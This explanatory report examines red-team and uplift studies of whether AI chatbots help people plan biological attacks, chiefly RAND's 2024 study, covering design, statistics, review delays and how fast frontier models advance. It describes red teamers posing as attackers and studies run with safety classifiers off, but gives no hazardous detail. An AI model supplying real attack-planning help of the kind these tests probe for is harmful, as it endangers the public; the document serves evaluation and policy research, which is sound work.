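# Think-tank red-team studies and the release pace of frontier AI models

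## What is a think-tank red-team study, and when is it out of date?

A red-team study of an AI model is a test in which people pose as malicious actors to see what the model would help them do. Some of these studies are run by think tanks, which are organisations that research policy questions for governments and the public. The longest studies concern biological weapons and take months. RAND, a large American think tank, tested two chatbots from summer 2023 and published the results in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reported no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with a chatbot's help and those written with the internet alone. Two and a half years later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still listed that result in a table of model generations as the evidence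 for a model released in 2024, although the RAND study had tested only the 2023 chatbots.

RAND had meanwhile published a very different view. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published on the last day of 2025, argued that the models of that time do raise the risk, and that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. It argued partly from historical cases and did not rerun the 2023 experiment, so the two publications don't strictly contradict each other, though they seem to if the reader doesn't know the dates. The first concerns chatbots from summer 2023, and the second concerns systems about two years newer.

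### Who runs the tests

RAND is a think tank that also operates four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), one for the Department of Homeland Security and three for the defence department. An FFRDC is a US research body that a government sponsor finances and an outside organisation runs, under access and publication rules that the sponsor sets. The federal procurement rule on these bodies, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, gives them more access to government and supplier data than an ordinary contractor gets, including some sensitive or proprietary data. In return, they must stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose their affairs fully to the sponsor.

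Some national laboratories are also FFRDCs. The *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2016) includes Argonne and Ames, which the Department of Energy sponsors. Such laboratories have working biologists and laboratory benches, which most policy institutes lack. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers at Los Alamos, another national laboratory, began assessing in July 2024 how OpenAI's model GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks.

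RAND's name on a report therefore doesn't show which role RAND was playing. The 2024 study was think-tank work. RAND funded it with gifts from supporters and its own operating income, its researchers used no classified information, and no government sponsor decided what could be published.

Other organisations specialise in the testing itself. SecureBio, a nonprofit, builds biological tests for AI models, and its *2025 in Review* says that all the leading developers cite SecureBio in their safety documents. Governments also have their own evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers test their own models too. Their teams see a model first and can work on versions that the public never gets, but Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a perceived conflict of interest will remain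 in any study that a company funds of its own product.

Much of the value of a think tank or an FFRDC here comes from having no model to sell. It also has subject experts. The 2024 study used 45 red teamers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, which helped design the study. Eight specialists in biology or security judged the plans. Think tanks and FFRDCs also have close links to government, often because people move between the two. Steph Guerra, who described RAND's recent biosecurity work on a RAND podcast (2026), had earlier worked at NIST, building up the federal government's capacity to test AI models.

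Each project needs a funder. FFRDCs also have a ceiling on staff time, and the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* notes that sponsors' yearly requests far exceed it. Research findings then go through internal and outside review before publication.

Pre-release access, a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it, is a separate problem. As Walsh observed, funding a nonprofit does not secure that permission. FFRDC status doesn't either, because the procurement rule gives a center access to government and supplier data but does not require an AI company to hand over an unreleased model.

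### Four kinds of evidence

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that AI developers set up. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts biological safety tests into benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and uplift studies. It divides uplift studies into those done on paper or a computer and those done in a physical laboratory. These four kinds of evidence are listed here roughly in order of cost and duration.

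A question-and-answer benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to create, asks about practical problems in virus research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that on one version of the test, the best models scored about 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent. Those scores measure what a model can answer, not whether a person could do anything with the answers. Some tests also ask the model to write a laboratory procedure, and grading then becomes the slow part. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, automated that step at RAND because expert graders are often costly and slow.

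In expert red teaming, specialists play an attacker, ask the model for help, and judge or submit what they get. In RAND's 2024 study, teams of three planned attacks for invented groups such as a doomsday cult, and experts scored the plans. RAND also assigned some teams at random to work without a chatbot, which most red-team exercises don't do. The study is therefore a hybrid of red teaming and an uplift trial, and later writers classify it as either.

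Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. An uplift trial measures this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, usually assigned at random. OpenAI ran a computer-based trial of GPT-4 in which participants worked individually to find the key pieces of information for one misuse scenario, and evaluators scored their written answers. Walsh quotes the company's conclusion that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

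What a study can show depends on its stated alternative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that the developer Reflection ran for its model Beam. Each participant had five hours and could use only the model assigned to them, either Beam or a competitor, Kimi K3. This design can show which of the two models helped more, but not whether either helps more than a search engine, which is the comparison that uplift normally refers to.

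In a laboratory uplift trial, participants do physical tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, some with a model's help and some without. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models refuse biological requests, describes a trial of this kind with models from mid-2025. The trial found no statistically significant overall uplift, but many participants in both groups failed to finish the workflow, which reduced its power to detect a difference. Such trials are expensive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a large study with non-experts that the forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit, are jointly funding.

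*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing the four studies' uplift estimates directly, and proposes separate measures for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. On that view, a model can outscore virologists on a written test while a laboratory trial detects no benefit, because a novice who knows what to do may still be unable to do it in the laboratory.

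Several of these examples ended in a null result. They did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. In RAND's main comparison of 12 teams, those with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Walsh noted that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants, though in RAND's case that would have meant that chatbots made the plans worse. In OpenAI's study, the difference would have counted as significant without a statistical correction that critics objected to.

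Developers and researchers sometimes treat a failure to detect an effect as proof that there is none. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", but the data as described can't support that. The report concedes that its trial was small, had a significant outlier and did not reach statistical significance.

### Publication lag and citation lag

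People often confuse publication lag with citation lag. Both start at the last test of a model. Publication lag ends when the result is published, and citation lag ends when someone uses the result in an argument or a decision.

Suppose a think tank runs its last test on 31 March 2025. The developer releases a stronger model in June, the think tank publishes on 31 December, and a witness quotes the finding at a hearing on 31 March 2027. The publication lag is nine months and the citation lag is twenty-four. A quicker review could have brought publication forward to September, but the witness would still have been quoting a two-year-old test.

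A study has one publication lag but a separate citation lag for each work that cites it. For RAND's 2024 report, the publication lag was about half a year. When *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cited the report, the citation lag was nearly three years, and most of that did not depend on how fast RAND worked.

The first delay gets most of the attention. In February 2026, Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* used the term "publication lag" for findings that are partly outdated when they appear. One of its examples was an Oxford study of chatbot health advice in which participants used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

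### Three ways to be out of date

The Oxford case is the familiar one, in which a stronger model exists. These studies usually test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and every frontier model is eventually superseded by a more capable one. People may keep using a superseded model, which is especially likely if it is an open-weight model such as Llama 3, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer can't recall the copies. A result about a superseded model may be a poor guide to the newest system but still describe a model that thousands of people have on their own machines.

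A study can also go out of date when the tested model's safeguards change, even if nobody has released a better model. Participants in RAND's study found that one of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, so they went back to ordinary search. Mouton and colleagues thought this likely explained why teams with that chatbot scored about the same as teams without one. If so, the study measured the chatbot's refusals in summer 2023 as well as its knowledge. A developer can loosen or tighten refusals without building a new model, and users can do the same with an open-weight model. A trial in which people use the public version of a chatbot measures refusals and knowledge together, but researchers can also test them separately. *BioTIER*, for example, tests only whether a model holds back on biological topics when someone asks it directly.

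The last way a study can go out of date is that people get better at using models. RAND gave each team a two-page introduction to working with an AI assistant, which made sense in 2023, when the tool was so new. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials and found that changing user skill was among the problems that weaken results. The same model with the same safeguards might help a practised user in 2026 more than it helped a beginner in 2023.

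It is hard to tell from RAND's own data how much more. A late-added team with long experience of language models got the highest score of all 15 teams, but that experience may not explain the result. The researchers attributed the team's biological score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature. Only four judges scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

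Paskov and colleagues raise a related problem with the comparison group. Many search engines now place an AI-written answer above their links, so a group with "the internet alone" in 2026 has help that RAND's control teams lacked. Repeating the 2023 design could therefore show less uplift than a study with a fixed baseline would.

A reader needs to know the exact model version, the state of its safeguards and the participants' experience to tell which of these changes has made a given result out of date. Mouton and colleagues described their participants but identified their chatbots only as "LLM A" and "LLM B", an omission that Walsh criticised two months after publication. A reader can safely assume that stronger models now exist, but cannot find out whether the safeguards on those two have changed.

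## Where do the months in a study go?

RAND's study of chatbots and biological attacks took more than five months from the first known test to publication, and its main teams had only seven weeks to work with the chatbots. The rest of the time went to judging, analysis, writing and review. RAND didn't publish a timetable, but one can be roughly reconstructed from dated chat logs, the acknowledgements and the reference list.

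### Fifteen teams and eight judges

Mouton and colleagues first wrote four scenarios, each specifying the attacker's aims and resources, the location and the target population. The attackers were the doomsday cult, which wanted a global catastrophe; a domestic terrorist group seeking attention for its cause; a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region for its political allies; and a private military company creating favourable conditions for someone else's conventional war.

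Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet. The other two also had a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), either LLM A or LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random, four without a chatbot and eight with one. It suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models.

The teams had seven calendar weeks, and each member could spend at most 80 hours, or about a day and a half a week. They worked on a protected network, accessed the chatbot through a custom chat window and used only English-language sources online. At the end, each team handed in a written attack plan.

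RAND also formed three extra teams, all working on the same scenario with a chatbot. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15. The third, made up of experienced chatbot users, got the top score. RAND added it after noticing that the main teams were struggling to get useful help from the chatbots.

Four of the eight judges were experts in biology and four in security. They scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for feasibility in their own field. RAND then combined the biological and operational scores into a "viability" score by taking the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. This penalises lopsided plans, which makes sense for an attack that fails if either half fails. A plan with 5 for biology and 1 for operations gets about 2.2, while a plan with 3 for both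 gets 3, even though both have an ordinary average of 3.

The judges first scored the plans individually and then met for two days. For each plan, the judge who gave the lowest score explained that score, then the judge who gave the highest explained theirs, and then the others added anything missing. Then they all scored the plan again.

### What 12 teams could detect

Plans by the internet-only teams averaged 3.52 for viability and plans by the chatbot teams averaged 3.30, a gap of 0.22 points (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower. The chatbot teams did somewhat worse on biology and somewhat better on operations. None of these differences was statistically significant.

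Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, or one full step on the scale. A much smaller change would not have stood out because there were few teams and their scores varied widely. Internet-only plans scored between 2.99 and 4.32, and chatbot plans between 1.98 and 5.11, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of half a point.

This can be checked against the published scores, which give a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. "Could have detected" also overstates the study's power a little. If chatbots added exactly one point, a study of this size would find a statistically significant effect only about half the time.

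Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would need a sample ten times larger to detect a gap of 0.22. That would mean 120 main teams with 360 people, who could spend up to 28,800 hours on the task instead of 2,880. Even this estimate looks too low. The smallest detectable gap normally shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap four and a half times smaller takes about 20 times as many teams, and a tenfold sample would detect a gap of roughly 0.32. The paper doesn't show the calculation, so it's hard to tell where the difference comes from.

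It's also not clear that anyone needs to detect a gain of 0.22 points, which on a nine-point scale would hardly change a policy. It would be more useful to decide in advance how large a gain would matter and choose a sample large enough to detect it. For a gain of half a point, the same rule gives about 48 teams, which is still a lot of people to recruit but far fewer than 120.

Adding participants to a study doesn't help much if hardly anyone can do the task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Only four of the 77 people with AI models and five of the 76 with the internet alone completed the core sequence. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is consistent with AI access either greatly lowering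 or greatly raising the success rate. The researchers learned more by tracking how far people got through each task. People with AI models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, though the two groups' final success rates did not differ significantly on any task.

A study can also gain sensitivity by comparing people with themselves. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had ten people without a science background alternate between working with and without AI models on successive sets of questions. This removes much of the noise from differences in ability, which was a large problem for RAND. Together with 47 people who did longer coding tasks under one condition each, these ten were enough to show that novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. But this design would be hard to use for attack plans, because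 a team that has spent 80 hours on one plan will bring what it learned to the next.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects the search for statistical power. The researchers ran volunteers through a test protocol and concluded that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's work. They argued that regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer. Part of this fits RAND's experience, since the chat logs and debriefs revealed the refusals that the scores alone could not explain. The claim about decisions is weaker. Zhang and colleagues point out that uplift trials at Anthropic, an AI developer, contributed to its decision to apply stricter safety protections to its model Claude Opus 4. That kind of decision requires at least a rough idea of the size of the effect,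 which a description of a few volunteers can't provide.

### The calendar

The earliest and latest chats that Mouton and colleagues quote, both from the main teams, are dated 16 August and 22 September 2023. If those teams all worked during the same seven weeks, they started between 4 and 16 August and finished between 22 September and 4 October. In October, RAND published a separate report on the study's method. Its newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) announced the final results on 25 January.

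Publication came 125 days after the last quoted chat. The true lag was probably somewhat shorter, because the teams may have used the chatbots after that date and the late-added team finished after the others. So the lag was about four months at most, and "half a year" is fair only if the count starts with the first tests in August.

The reference list helps divide up those 125 days. Many of its web links have an access date of 1 November 2023, including those to the public health pages used to show that the chatbots were repeating public information. That suggests a draft existed by then. The newest items are a news article from 30 December and a paper revised on 2 January 2024, so someone was still editing the text about three weeks before publication.

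If this reading is right, judging, analysis and drafting took about 40 days, and review, revision and editing took about 85, including the holidays. The dividing line is a guess, because someone may have checked all the links on 1 November while the analysis was still going on.

| Stage | What RAND disclosed about its timing |
|---|---|
| Writing scenarios and a scoring scale | No dates |
| Arranging model access and building the chat window | No dates |
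| Recruiting 45 participants, with any ethics approval | No dates, and no mention of ethics approval |
| Planning by the 12 main teams | Seven weeks, with quoted chats from 16 August to 22 September 2023 |
| Planning by the late-added team | Later start and finish than the others, but no dates |
| Judging | A two-day meeting after individual scoring, but no dates |
| Analysing scores and chat logs | No dates |
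| Drafting | No dates, but many links checked on 1 November |
| Review, revision and editing | No dates, but sources as recent as 2 January 2024 |
| Publication | 25 January 2024 |

The gaps matter most at the start of the study. Nobody outside RAND can tell whether the preparation took six weeks or six months. In the acknowledgements, RAND thanks AI companies for secure access to the models, which suggests that it had to negotiate that access.

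The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is better documented. Participants worked from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session, and that gap is about three times as long as the laboratory work. The researchers had registered their main outcomes in advance and fixed a statistical plan before they knew which group was which. But they added further statistical models because completion rates were low, and they also analysed chat transcripts and progress through individual steps. Researchers can't plan all of this work in advance, because they don't yet know which results will need explaining.

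A new model can come out during a long testing phase. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the ten participants without a science background worked over two months, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection. The researchers made it available to participants, but only 11 percent used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. If more people had switched, the study would have mixed results from two sets of models.

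### Review before publication

A study of this kind can go through four separate checks. They happen at different times and protect different people, so treating them as one long review is misleading.

Red teamers and trial participants are human subjects, and US federal rules generally require **ethics approval** before research on people starts, unless the project is exempt. Some projects qualify for a lighter procedure, such as the one described in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Expedited Review Policy* (2022) for that FFRDC. Hong and colleagues obtained approval for their trial, which put novices in a working laboratory. Mouton and colleagues don't mention an ethics board for their RAND study, in which professionals did desk research at much smaller risk.

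The approval step comes before the last test, so it adds nothing to the publication lag. But if researchers have to name exact model versions in their application and then wait, the models can be older by the time they are tested. An approval that covers a class of models would avoid this.

**Quality review** checks whether the work is sound. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) apply when a project starts, while it is under way and when a draft is ready. They call for timely as well as rigorous work, but set no time limits for review at any of these stages.

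The acknowledgements in the 2024 report list nine people who commented on, reviewed or approved the paper, not counting the coordinator and the editor. Three peer reviewers, a terrorism scholar from Georgetown University and a RAND vice president commented on it. A programme director and two associate directors reviewed it and oversaw the quality process, and another manager gave final approval. The separate report on the method had its own final management review.

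Other research bodies use a similar sequence with different numbers of reviewers. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, send a finished draft to outside experts for written comments. After the authors revise it, one or two other experts judge whether the revision properly addresses the comments. RTI Press' *Information and Instructions for Reviewers* requires at least two expert reviews for most of the research institute's publications, but only one for a short brief. Two of the press's editors also read every manuscript.

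RAND overstated its result despite having nine readers. The report's key findings place attack planning beyond the chatbots' "capability frontier", partly on the evidence that no plan was good enough to carry out. But the plans made with only the internet weren't good enough either, which shows that the task was hard, not that the chatbots added nothing. Walsh made a different objection, that RAND had drawn a conclusion about the risk of an attack from a study of planning alone. RAND was more careful in the body of the report, where it stated that the results could not disprove the existence of risk.

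**A check for hazardous information** is a review of whether publication would help an attacker. Mouton and colleagues edited the prompts in the chats they printed so that readers could not see how the teams had obtained the answers. They withheld the chatbots' names for a different reason, to avoid giving a misleading impression of any one model. They don't name a separate body that checked the text for hazards, but Hong and colleagues had an advisory board that assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised it.

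The time needed for **sponsor and security clearance** depends on who paid for the study and what the researchers saw. RAND's 2023 study had no government sponsor and used no classified sources, so it avoided most of this step, though it isn't clear whether the AI companies that provided access saw the draft. At a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), the sponsor may have to review the text before release, as may security officials or a company if the study draws on classified or confidential data. The researchers don't control how long those reviews take.

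### Which stages could be shorter?

Mouton and colleagues knew that larger studies would take more time and money, and suggested ways to save some of both. One was to let judges work separately, in their own time, and discuss only the plans on which they strongly disagreed. The authors wrote that the eight judges had mostly agreed from the start and that discussion had changed the scores only modestly.

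In the report, the formal judging process lowered scores by more than half a point on average, which is over twice the gap between the chatbot and internet-only teams. Dropping the discussion would not harm the comparison if discussion lowers every plan's score by about the same amount, but it could change the result if some kinds of plan lose more than others. RAND has the scores from before and after the meeting and could check this.

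A study shouldn't discuss some plans in full and skip others. The late-added team's plan, which didn't go through the formal process, scored 5.24. Subtracting half a point would put it at 4.74, below the best main team's 5.11. If judges worked asynchronously and discussed only the disputed plans, the same problem could arise on a larger scale, unless RAND also checked how much discussion shifts an undisputed score.

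The time saved is hard to estimate. The meeting took two days, so most of the saving would come from not having to find two days when eight experts are free. Automated grading like the system Persaud and colleagues built could save more, but its accuracy needs more study, and a plan of attack is much less standard than a laboratory protocol, which matters for grading.

RAND's other main idea was to give every team the same background information in advance, or even a first outline of a plan. Teams in 2023 had interpreted their scenarios differently. Some settled for lesser aims, and one internet-only team used the first page of its plan to dispute its scenario's premise. Members also differed in their knowledge of relevant biology and in their other commitments. A shared starting point would save hours and remove some of these differences.

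Background material can give participants some of the help that the chatbot would otherwise provide. Zhang and colleagues gave participants a key scientific paper at the start of one task, and thought this had probably reduced the measurable benefit of having AI models, since models help people find and understand such sources. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives a similar warning about training participants to use AI, which can reduce differences between them but can introduce new ones if done carelessly.

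It therefore seems safe to standardise what a chatbot isn't supposed to supply. RAND could explain what counts as success in a scenario, what resources the attacker has and how long the plan should be. It should be much more careful about handing out biological background or a draft plan. Mouton and colleagues also argued elsewhere in the report that too much standardisation makes red teaming brittle, because real attackers don't behave as expected.

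Having the teams work full time would be a simpler way to save time. RAND spread 80 hours of work, or two ordinary working weeks, over seven weeks. Doing it in two would bring the results forward by five weeks without cutting anyone's hours. RAND may not have done this because it would have had to free 45 specialists from their other work at the same time. Tired teams might also write worse plans, but that would apply to teams with and without a chatbot. Laboratory trials can't be shortened as much this way, because cells take days to grow however many hours the participants work.

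None of this shortens the longest stretch, the roughly 85 days between the apparent first draft and publication. Reviewers could read the design and planned analysis while the teams are still working, leaving only the results to check afterward. RAND's standards already provide for reviews at the start and in the middle of a project. The separate October report also made the method public before the results were ready. Experts on hazardous information could also agree in advance on what to leave out, although they would still need to read the final text.

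On Think Tanks, a website about how such organisations work, describes internal review as quicker and argues that a policy paper doesn't need the scrutiny of a doctoral thesis, since its mistakes are seldom disastrous. That is reasonable for most policy papers but risky for a study that might wrongly reassure a government about biological weapons. A think tank could instead publish a short brief first, after one expert review and a full hazard check. The brief would give the model versions, test dates, scores and margins of error, and leave the broader conclusions for the full report. The main drawback is that many readers would see only the brief, so its one reviewer would need to check the summary as closely as the statistics.

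## How far do models advance while a study is under way?

At the recent pace, the leading score on a general index of AI capability rises about seven points in the six months a study might take to publish, and three or four new models take the lead. Epoch AI, the research institute that produces the index, describes an eight-point gap as similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures are averages, and the leading score rises unevenly. RAND's 2024 report had not fallen behind on the index at all by the time it was published, and its entire gap has developed since.

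### Seven points in six months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI computes it from more than 50 benchmarks, using its own test runs and scores reported by developers and benchmark creators. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, a leading model of August 2025, at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Points aren't percentages, and a model at 150 isn't "15 percent better" than one at 130.

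The frontier score on a given date is the highest score of any model released by then. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier from December 2021 to December 2025, and the best fit had a bend in April 2024. The frontier rose by about 8 points a year before the bend and about 15 after it, with a 90 percent interval of 13 to 18 for the later rate. The date of the bend is much less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI started with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found a rise of 14 points a year from September 2024. The two later rates give nearly the same estimate of a lag.

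The top-ranked model has also changed more often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders through June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. Over those 28 months, the lead changed about 7.3 times a year.

Two simple estimates follow from these rates:

- expected gain = yearly growth × lag in years
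- expected changes of leader = changes per year × lag in years

At 15 points a year, frontier models advance 7.5 points during a six-month lag, or 7 points at the newer rate. Uncertainty in the growth rate puts the 7.5-point estimate between 6.5 and 9. The leading model changes 7.3 times a year, or about 3.6 times in six months. When a witness quotes a two-year-old test, frontier models have advanced about 30 points since then, and the lead has changed about 15 times.

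Both formulas assume steady progress, which is only roughly right. The table below splits the period since January 2024 into half-years, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Half-year | Frontier at start | Frontier at end | Gain | Changes of leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 126.2 | 130.0 | 3.8 | 4 |
| July to December 2024 | 130.0 | 142.7 | 12.7 | 2 |
| January to June 2025 | 142.7 | 147.5 | 4.8 | 3 |
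| July to December 2025 | 147.5 | 155.1 | 7.6 | 4 |
| January to June 2026 | 155.1 | 162.5 | 7.4 | 4 |

The largest gain came in the half-year with the fewest changes of leader, when o1-mini and o1 became OpenAI's first reasoning models to top the index. A study that finished testing in August 2024 and came out in January 2025 would have missed far more progress than the formula predicts, while one run half a year later would have missed less. The number of new leaders shows how soon the best model in a study is overtaken, but it is a poor guide to how much better the new leader is.

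Some changes of leader reflect very small differences in score. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and the 90 percent intervals around such scores are usually several points wide. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in, which can change which model is ahead. In the July count in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by a fraction of a point, but in the September data Fable 5 is slightly ahead.

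A more serious limit for this subject is that the ECI measures general capability rather than biological skill, and it is an even poorer measure of how much a model helps a person do laboratory work. A developer could gain several points by improving a model's mathematics and coding while its advice on a failed experiment stayed about as good as before. That advice could also improve with little change in the score. The index also leaves out a public model's refusals, which may have mattered a good deal in RAND's study. It roughly tracks how far the field has moved, but its points don't measure risk.

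### What the frontier did between testing and publication

The next table applies scores from the September 2026 edition to five publications. It uses only that edition because mixing editions would add small differences unrelated to progress.

| Publication | Tests | Models | Frontier at last test | Published | Frontier at publication | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | August to September or early October 2023 | Two unnamed chatbots | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 25 January 2024 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 0 |
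| Romero-Severson and colleagues | No dates given | ChatGPT o1 | At least 142.7 (o1) | 15 December 2025 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | At most 12.4 |
| Brent and McKelvey | Not an uplift trial | Not applicable | Not applicable | 31 December 2025 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | Not applicable |
| Hong and colleagues | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | Current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 18 February 2026 | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 6.2 |
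| Zhang and colleagues | Midpoint about 22 May 2025 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | 147.1 at the midpoint (o3) | 2026 | At least 155.1 | At least 8.0 from the midpoint |

RAND's publication lag did not make its report out of date on this measure, because GPT-4 led the index while the teams were working and still led on the day the report came out. Claude 3 Opus overtook it 35 days later, by 0.3 points. The first leader whose 90 percent interval lies wholly above GPT-4's was o1-mini in September 2024, more than seven months after publication. By the time *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cited the report in 2026, the frontier was about 36 points higher. All of that rise came after publication, so a faster review at RAND would not have narrowed the gap.

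RAND's two unnamed chatbots could still have been well behind the frontier, because the models available that summer differed widely. On the index, Meta's Llama 2-70B scores 113.6, Anthropic's Claude 2 scores 119.5 and the first version of GPT-4 scores 126.2. The gap of more than 12 points between Llama 2-70B and GPT-4 equals about ten months of progress at the current rate. The choice of chatbot could therefore have left the study further behind the frontier than a long delay would today.

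The two formulas work well for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Over its 180-day publication lag, they predict a gain of 7.4 points and 3.6 changes of leader, and the actual figures were 6.2 points and four changes. But the gain came in steps. Sixty days after the last laboratory session, the frontier had risen by only 0.3 points. After 90 days it had risen by 3.1, because Google had just released Gemini 3 Pro. If the researchers had published in October 2025, their results would have been practically current on the index, but they could not have known this when they planned the analysis. A team that shortens its lag by a month may gain nothing, or it may publish just before a big release.

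Zhang and colleagues don't give start or end dates for their two months of written tests in the main text of their paper. But Claude Opus 4 came out on 22 May 2025, halfway through their data collection, so the tests probably ran from about late April to late June.

Brent and McKelvey ran no trial, so the table can show only how advanced frontier models were when they published their argument. Their evidence is only as current as the models they discuss, which may be much older than the publication.

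### Two answers from the same generation of models

Index points do not seem to translate neatly into uplift. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested mid-2025 models of about the same strength, with a large overlap between the two sets, but their results are far apart.

The 153 novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues spent eight weeks in a physical laboratory, working on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Both groups had internet access, and one also had AI models from the three main American developers. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The developers' safety classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests, were off.

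Only 5.2 percent of participants with AI models and 6.6 percent of those without completed the core sequence of three tasks. The researchers had planned for 40.4 and 18.8 percent, and the subject experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 27 and 12 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

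The researchers then fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks while allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the core sequence has the same upper limit by coincidence.) They put the probability of any benefit at about 85 percent. They added this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance. It is still probably the best single estimate from the trial, because it draws on far more data than nine successes.

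The benefit varied by task. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. In the molecular-cloning task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner but weren't noticeably better at requesting the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

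Zhang and colleagues instead had their participants answer questions and write code, with as much as 13 hours for the longest tasks. The fourfold gain in accuracy that they reported is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, which is roughly three and a half times as many correct answers, so "four times as accurate" slightly overstates a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, AI models raised the novices' average score from 5.1 to 27.7 percent, above the experts' 22 percent.

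Refusals are unlikely to explain why the two trials found different amounts of uplift. Hong and colleagues found less, even though they had the classifiers switched off, which should have raised it. In the other trial, about 90 percent of participants who had AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. On a written test, a model can supply the answer, and the participant only has to recognise it and write it down. In a laboratory, the participant also has to handle the equipment, notice when something has gone wrong and do the next step properly several days later. The outcomes are also hard to compare directly, because success in the core sequence required three tasks in a row, while a written test gives credit for each question. The participants differed too. Half of Hong's novices were studying or had studied biological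 science, though they had little laboratory experience. The ten people who did most of Zhang's written tests came from fields such as English and philosophy.

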